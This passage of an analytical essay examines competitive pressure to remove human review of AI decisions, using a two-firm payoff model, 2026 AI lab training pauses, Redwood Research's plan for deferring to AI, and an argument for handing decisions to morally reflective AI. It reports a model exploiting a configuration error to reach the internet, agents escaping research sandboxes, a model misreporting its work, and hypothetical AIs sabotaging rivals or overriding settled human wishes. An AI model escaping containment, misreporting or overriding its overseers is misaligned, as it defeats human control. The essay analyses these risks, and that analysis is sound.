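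In the meantime, Barak suggests that AI systems should follow detailed written rules and, where the rules have a gap, do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. Only people would change the rules. This works for the look-alike tablets, since any jury would object to them. But in 1957 even newspapers disagreed about what the Pope's answer meant for patients on ventilators, and a jury asked about muted grief might be just as confused. Barak acknowledges another drawback: an AI tied to typical opinion would never have sided with the abolitionists while they were a minority. His rule stops AI from imposing new norms but doesn't help people reach them sooner.

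### The cases people remember

People who write about technology and morality tend to choose episodes that have ended, which makes norms seem to catch up faster than they do. Suppose ten technologies each raised a question in 1990. People settled four of the questions after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, an average of 12.5, but the other six are still open in 2026. If we include those six at the 36 years they have lasted so far, the average is 26.6 years, and it will keep rising.

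Unsettled questions are easy to find. Hopster and colleagues include meat in their study because they think a moral revolution against factory farming may still be under way. The ethics of editing human embryos has been unsettled for decades, even though the safety rules for recombinant DNA took only three years.

People also tend to forget quick and quiet changes, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. Home pregnancy tests, which one historian called a "private revolution", attracted little public attention when they became available in the late 1970s. Many everyday technologies probably caused no moral argument. The remembered cases are therefore mostly those slow enough to cause a dispute, but not so slow that the dispute never ended. An average of four such cases is very little help in predicting how long the next lag will be.

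Asilomar is a weak precedent for how quickly norms can catch up with a technology. The biologists paused before anybody was selling a product, relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the same public funder. AI companies also paused some training in 2026, but they already had products, investors and rivals. The biologists had a much easier question, since they were trying to prevent an accident that everyone would have recognised as an accident.

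### Did people endorse the outcome or get used to it?

Most people in rich countries now accept IVF, and few worry about brain death. Swierstra describes enthusiasts who think people always come to accept new technologies. They argue that vaccinations, trains and IVF all shocked people at first, and that today's shocking technologies will become routine too. He cites the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds – Industry Applies – Man Conforms". Swierstra rejects this view because people also shape technologies to fit their values. But if the enthusiasts were right, public acceptance would be as weak a sign of success as the Senate's acceptance of commercial radio, and the case for optimism about delegation would be weaker.

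Public opinion can reverse without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 40% of adults approve of a technology when it arrives, and 80% of those who grow up with it approve. If about 2% of adults die each year and younger people replace them, about 40% of the adult population is new after 25 years, and overall approval reaches 56%, a majority. The younger people may have good reasons for their view, but most of them have never seriously considered living without the technology.

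One way to distinguish endorsement from habit is to see whether acceptance survives new information. Drivers accepted leaded petrol for half a century without knowing what it did to children, and support for it collapsed once people learned. Approval of IVF has held up much better, lasting through decades of evidence about millions of births.

Another way is to compare countries, as with British and American broadcasting. Britain and Germany both allow IVF for infertile couples, but in 1990 Britain permitted embryo research up to 14 days, while Germany passed a law that effectively banned it. Their rules are still very different. Japan took much longer than the US to accept brain death. After a surgeon there transplanted a heart in 1968, critics claimed that the donor had not been dead, and prosecutors investigated him but brought no charges. Japan did not pass a law allowing transplants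 from brain-dead donors until 1997, and at first the law treated brain death as death only for people who had agreed in writing to donate.

These comparisons suggest that people in different countries reach similar views when a technology serves a wish they already had, such as having a child. When they had no settled wish, their answers depend more on local history, such as a scandal or an influential committee. That doesn't make the answers wrong, since people with different religions and political traditions can reasonably disagree. But it makes it harder to say that people discovered what they had wanted all along. The grief-dulling drug involves both cases. Countries would probably agree on wanting to prevent dementia, but might disagree for decades about dulling grief.

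A debate can also end without being resolved. Nickel and colleagues noticed that in all three of their cases, the contraceptive pill, the pregnancy test and brain death, the record of people's uncertainty eventually stops, even if public controversy continues. They suggest that people may have found answers, or that the issue became so political that people stopped looking for them. Brain death shows signs of both. Doctors use the concept every day, but New Jersey still lets families reject it on religious grounds, and an attempt to revise the US model act stalled in 2023 because its drafters could not agree.

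People can compare countries in this way only while some of them can choose differently without losing too much. Germany could keep a stricter rule on embryos than Britain because it lost little besides some research. A country that kept stricter rules on AI than its rivals might lose much more.

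## Does competition push people out of decisions?

A country that insisted on human review of AI decisions while its rivals did not might give up much of its trade and military strength. Companies could face the same choice. People might then stop reviewing AI decisions even though they would rather continue, and incremental delegation would fail because anyone who delegated in small steps would fall too far behind their rivals.

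In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal Science published in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may have to deploy them widely and "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions, or risk being outcompeted". AI systems would then have no need to plot for influence, because people would hand it to them. This could happen even if nobody is reckless. John Schulman expected pressure to remove approvals simply because they slow things down, and reviewers can answer only so many questions. Competition adds to that pressure, because slower organizations can lose ground to their rivals.

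### Markets, states and culture

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano said that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". He then qualified this by saying that most people want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical, so without competition the problem might be about a third as large. He also described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do. Refusing is a much smaller sacrifice if everyone else refuses too.

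In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano imagined how delegating to AI might go wrong without any AI openly rebelling. Machine learning is better at goals people can measure than at goals they can't, so it is easier to raise someone's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. He expected companies, police forces and legislatures to pursue such measures more and more effectively. People would correct the worst results until the corrections became too complicated for them. A state that slowed down would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer.

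The hospital network could face this problem on a small scale. If hospitals compete for patients on published dementia rates, a network benefits from offering the grief-dulling drug, because nobody publishes figures for grief.

Christiano also thought that people could not easily reverse such changes. He told AXRP that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything would be an AI, and the AIs could stop people from taking the work back. But he was describing what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want. In the comments on his 2019 post, he said his median expectation was that people would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that a partial failure would last, because people with fairly reliable AI would use it to make more reliable AI and undo most of the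 damage, unless they had already lost the power to do so.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument to whole societies. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A state that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI profits, that reason would weaken. Firms that kept strict human oversight would fall behind firms that did not. Firms that expected to automate a job would also stop training people to do it, and would later have fewer people able to check the AI's work.

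Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures reinforce each other. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of their profits to influence legislators and public opinion. The researchers also note that culture largely shapes what people want. If AI systems wrote most of the stories people read and competed for their attention, the hospital board's view of grief would form in a culture that nobody had designed to help the board think clearly.

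The paper gives reasons to expect such a process but does not measure one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People could interrupt that progress. Whether those who resist the pressure will be displaced also depends on how much a firm gains by giving in, which varies widely between industries.

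### Two firms

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. Each spends 5 on having people review its AI system's decisions, so each earns 50 − 5 = 45. If one firm drops review, it becomes faster and takes 70 of the market, leaving 30 for its rival. But dropping review also brings accidents, which cost the firm an expected amount L. Each firm then earns:

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
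|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 45 | 25 |
| Firm drops review | 70 − L | 50 − L |

If the rival keeps review, a firm earns more by dropping it when 70 − L is more than 45, so when L is below 25. If the rival has dropped review, the firm earns more by dropping it too when 50 − L is more than 25, which again means L below 25. The firm's better choice therefore doesn't depend on what its rival does. But if both drop review, each earns 50 − L, and when L is above 5 that is less than the 45 each would earn if both kept it. So for any L between 5 and 25, both firms drop review and both end up worse off. If L is 10, for example, each earns 40 instead of 45.

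Both firms would gain from a law requiring them to keep review. They would also keep it without such a law if L, their expected cost from accidents, were more than 25. L includes only what the firm itself pays, so liability can raise it. Suppose dropping review causes the public an expected 100 of harm. The firm drops review if courts make it pay a tenth of that, since L is then 10, but keeps review if they make it pay more than a quarter. Bengio and colleagues proposed holding developers responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development and restrict how much the systems may do alone.

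Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. A 1% chance of causing 10,000 of harm is also an expected cost of 100, but a firm worth 500 can lose at most 500, so L is at most 1% of 500, or 5. A law could require the firm to insure against the full amount. The firm would then pay for the risk in advance through its premium, if an insurer was willing to sell the policy.

Liability also deters less when the harm comes later. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the temptation to take visible gains now while the risk of a catastrophe builds up unmeasured. If L is 30 but half of the accidents will happen after the manager leaves, the manager may count only 15 and drop review.

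When intent runs out, L may be close to zero. Suppose two hospital networks could offer the grief-dulling drug. One board wants two years to think about it, while the other offers the drug immediately and attracts patients who fear dementia. Courts have never recognised a muted sense of loss as an injury, so nobody can sue over it and the quick network pays no damages. The careful board may then approve the drug early to keep its patients, losing the time in which it might have formed a view.

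### Industries that forgo speed

Timothy B. Lee thought the warning from Bengio and Hinton showed "a failure of imagination". He wrote in Understanding AI that many organisations could already be far more productive with less oversight, and software engineers at big banks and health care providers say the same. These organisations remain cautious because, in industries such as finance, medicine, aviation and car manufacturing, the legal and reputational damage from a serious mistake far outweighs the benefit of greater speed. A video game start-up might skip formal code review, while a large hospital system might spend months testing an update. Lee expected AI to push some firms to take more risks, but did not find it plausible that competition would make them abandon human review.

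In the two-firm example, Lee questions whether a firm that alone drops review would take 70 of the market. If it takes only 52, dropping review pays only when L is below 7. One of his readers noted that 30% of Google's code was AI-generated but its engineers were only 10% faster, which suggests that writing code quickly may not win a firm many customers. Some customers may even prefer the careful firm. If the firm that alone drops review falls to 40, review pays even when L is zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that the ability to verify AI work can be a lasting competitive advantage.

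Another reader commented on Lee's article that workers who keep hearing about a superhuman AI will defer to it, as people defer to experts. The reader added that lawyers, academics and journalists had already accepted false output from AI. Lee replied that some of those lawyers got into serious trouble and that their profession had learned to check AI output. The reader answered that law and medicine are unusual because they have institutions that punish such mistakes.

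This exchange supports a narrower version of Lee's argument. A judge reads the brief, and the opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for invented cases, so a careless lawyer is likely to be caught and punished. Banks and hospitals are cautious partly because regulators penalize carelessness. Rules can therefore limit competitive pressure, but newer industries without such rules may be less cautious. A regulator could protect both boards in the case of the grief-dulling drug by requiring a long trial before any network offers it. Drug regulators already require trials, but usually to test whether a drug is safe and effective, which is easier than testing whether people want what it does.

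Lee's cautious industries also mostly serve people who can wait. A bodyguard or an army often cannot wait, as another of his readers objected. If the two firms in the example were armies, one that dropped review alone might take the whole market, and no court could make it pay for accidents. Its commanders might still fear starting a war by accident, which would be a large L of a different kind. But if each side expects the other to automate its response, commanders have to weigh that fear against the fear of reacting too late. Lee answers that generals will leave only tactical decisions to machines, but that depends on those decisions staying small.

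Liability also has a gap unrelated to speed. One reader imagined an AI that matches people in social and technical skill and never tires. Giving it the job of oversight would seem natural, and refusing might even look like prejudice. If AI reviewers catch as many accidents as people do, raising L preserves review but gives the firm no reason to have a person do it. That is fine for look-alike tablets. But when nobody has settled a choice, the person's role is to form a wish about it, and the firm owes nothing if nobody forms one.

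Legislators can close that gap only by requiring a person to take part in the decision. California's legislature has voted for such a rule, which would stop employers from firing someone on an AI system's decision alone. Firing suits this kind of rule because each decision affects an identifiable worker who is likely to complain, and every employer in the state would bear a similar burden. But a manager who approved every dismissal without reading the file might still satisfy the rule.

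### What AI companies did in 2026

AI developers are a hard test for Lee's view because they compete fiercely, work at the speed of software, and face few laws that require them to slow down. Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for when its models need stronger safeguards, that it would pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company dropped this promise. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the two-firm example predicts, since the commitment now applies mainly when a pause would put the company at less of a disadvantage.

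Yet companies did pause later that year. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Staff at AI companies have also published an open letter about pacing the development of the most capable models.

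OpenAI paused training again that month after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that during the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before training resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities.

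On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to work on safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company had first sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier, so the delay could disappoint new investors. A few hours after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than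 people a superintelligence could become.

In the two-firm example, a firm that stops alone loses. OpenAI's pauses are easy to reconcile with this because each followed an incident that made L larger and more visible. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way and is the best evidence here against a simple version of the competition argument.

Anthropic also lost fairly little ground by pausing. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, a rival that kept working during a six-week pause would gain about 27% in task length, and one that kept working during an 11-day pause would gain about 6%. Anthropic's real disadvantage would be smaller, since UA.News reports that it continued smaller-scale research, which would make up part of the delay. Short pauses show that companies can stop for a while without disaster, but not whether a company would stop for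 two years while its rivals carried on.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discussed Amodei's announcement in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He complained that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is too optimistic, a delay of a few weeks is unlikely to be enough.

Amodei thinks voluntary steps fall short, and wants federal law to require risk assessments before companies train a model and before they release it. He also wants tests by government or licensed bodies, independent evaluators working inside each company with the access of an employee, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A firm caught in the two-firm trap would want a law like this, but so would a leading firm that hoped to keep its rivals behind, so support for regulation doesn't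 reveal which motive a company has.

The proposal for evaluators addresses a real weakness in voluntary agreements, which is that cheating can be profitable if it stays hidden long enough. Suppose that L is 10, and that the two firms agree to keep review for as long as neither cheats. A firm that secretly drops review earns 60 a year instead of 45. Once its rival finds out, both drop review and earn 40. Suppose also that each firm counts a year's profit as worth 90% of the previous year's. If the rival finds out after one year, the cheat has gained 15 but then loses 5 every year, and those losses are worth 45, so cheating is unprofitable. If the rival takes three years to find out, the gain is worth about 41 and the later losses only about 36, so cheating is profitable. Evaluators who find out quickly can therefore hold an agreement together without punishing anybody. They would fail if their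 checks became a formality, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns often happens to independent audits. The agreement would also fail if a single year's lead won customers who never came back, because the rival could no longer threaten to win them back by dropping review too.

These pauses all concerned the training of new models. During the same period, companies were taking people out of decisions in ordinary work. People reviewed a shrinking share of code changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied, and Anthropic made automated checks the default in Claude Code. Incremental delegation requires companies to do both, but delaying one big project seems easier than keeping thousands of small approvals.

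### Preparing to defer

Some researchers think Lee's critics will turn out to be right, and have moved on to what people should do then. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, takes this view in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). The post says that avoiding deference will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as AI improves. In full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks from other AI projects and deciding strategy.

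Redwood would much prefer to have more time and considers rushed deference very dangerous. If there is a rush, it advises deferring to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, roughly at the level of the best human experts, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. Waiting for a more capable system would save little time. For example, if people need four months to make deference safe, and the work they then hand over would take people twenty months, a system 20 times as fast as people would finish it in a month, for a total of five months. A system 500 times as fast would finish it in about a day, saving less than a month.

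The plan depends on what Redwood calls a Basin of Good Deference. AI systems are in this basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that their successors are more so, without causing a catastrophe in the process. The idea resembles Christiano's basin of corrigibility, but it also requires judgement to improve from one generation to the next, because a perfectly corrigible system might still make a terrible strategic choice.

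Staying in the basin takes work, and a developer has only as much time for it as its lead over less careful rivals allows. If a developer needs six months of work on its models' abilities to reach a position it can hold, and each month requires two more weeks of safety work, it will take nine months. A rival that skips the safety work takes six, so the developer needs a three-month lead. Its AI systems could also gain time by persuading governments to slow everyone down. Redwood's author guesses that, after a good start, AI systems with a lead of about a month would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

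That guess depends on a lot. The author is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to enter. Helping later deference go well is itself a task whose results people cannot check. The post also mostly assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and with AI systems that behave differently when tested, although GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its own work in 2026. Jeremy Gillen's criticism of Christiano's basin applies here too, because developers could fix every fault they can see and still miss the important ones.

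One feature of Redwood's plan suits missing intent well. People would stay in control of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth, while AI systems deal with immediate dangers and keep options open. An AI that follows this plan doesn't need to know what the hospital board should think about grief, as long as it keeps the question open.

But keeping a question open can require decisions that people would want to make themselves. The post mentions coordinating with foreign adversaries and sabotaging them as ways to gain time. Similarly, an AI could give the board two years to think by getting the rival network's programme shut down, and patients there might lose their memories as a result. Redwood accepts that the AI systems can ask people for advice, but expects this to become too slow eventually. The hard part would be deciding which strategic choices are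 also choices about values, and under full deference, the AI systems would often decide this.

### Handing over on purpose

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further and argues that people should want to hand over most high-stakes decisions. The blogger expects AI systems to eventually become so much more capable that selection pressures will favour handing decisions to them. In this view, the likely alternative to a deliberate handover is a drift towards systems that care only about profit, so competition is a reason to choose carefully which systems take over. Forethought, a research organisation where the blogger was a visiting scholar, published the essay in its newsletter as a personal guest post.

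The essay argues that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions and fast enough for a rapidly changing world. Nearly every past society has done things that people now find appalling, and ours is probably no exception. If conscious software becomes possible, most future beings may be digital, and human voters could easily ignore their suffering. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants AI systems to keep reflecting on morality and change their values when they find good reasons, because systems that preserved present human values would also preserve present mistakes.

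Before delegating, people should have strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming and that they have stable preferences, great intelligence and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. The systems should also be excellent philosophers, which people could test with benchmarks and by asking professional philosophers to compare them with the best humans.

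The philosophy test is the weakest of these. Professional philosophers disagree about the questions the essay treats as most important, such as whether adding a barely happy person to the world makes it better. They could recognise careful argument, but they could not score an AI's answers against known ones, and a persuasive but mistaken AI would also argue skilfully. The essay suggests asking the AI whether objective moral truths exist once people are confident of its ability, so the essay's plan depends on a test nobody can mark.

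The essay's estimates are guesses, and much of its argument depends on them. It supposes that if there are no moral facts, reflective AI would produce a world that compromises between reasonable moral views, and that a world without a handover would have less than a tenth of that value. If the compromise world is worth 10, the other is worth less than 1. Handing over would then look better even with an 85% chance of a worthless outcome, since 15% of 10 is 1.5. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend this gamble and wants strong evidence of safety first, but anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to distrust the figures.

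The essay compares a handover to representative democracy, in which voters also give up most decisions but can dismiss their representatives at the next election. One proposed route to a handover is to grant political rights to digital minds, which could then vastly outnumber human voters, so people could not take the decisions back by voting. This resembles the loss of control that Christiano described, although Bentham's Bulldog expects the new majority to be wise.

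This kind of handover would also include cases where human intent has not run out. The essay predicts that people might disbelieve an AI's moral conclusions, or accept them and do nothing, and treats this as a reason to let AI decide. In those cases people have a settled wish, and the AI would be acting against it. That might still be the better outcome if the AI were right about morality, but it would no longer be delegation.

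To make the idea more acceptable, the essay proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and reflective AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. The hospital board would gain little from this because its patients live on Earth. It would still have to decide for itself whether to offer the grief-dulling drug, with a rival network ready to offer it first.
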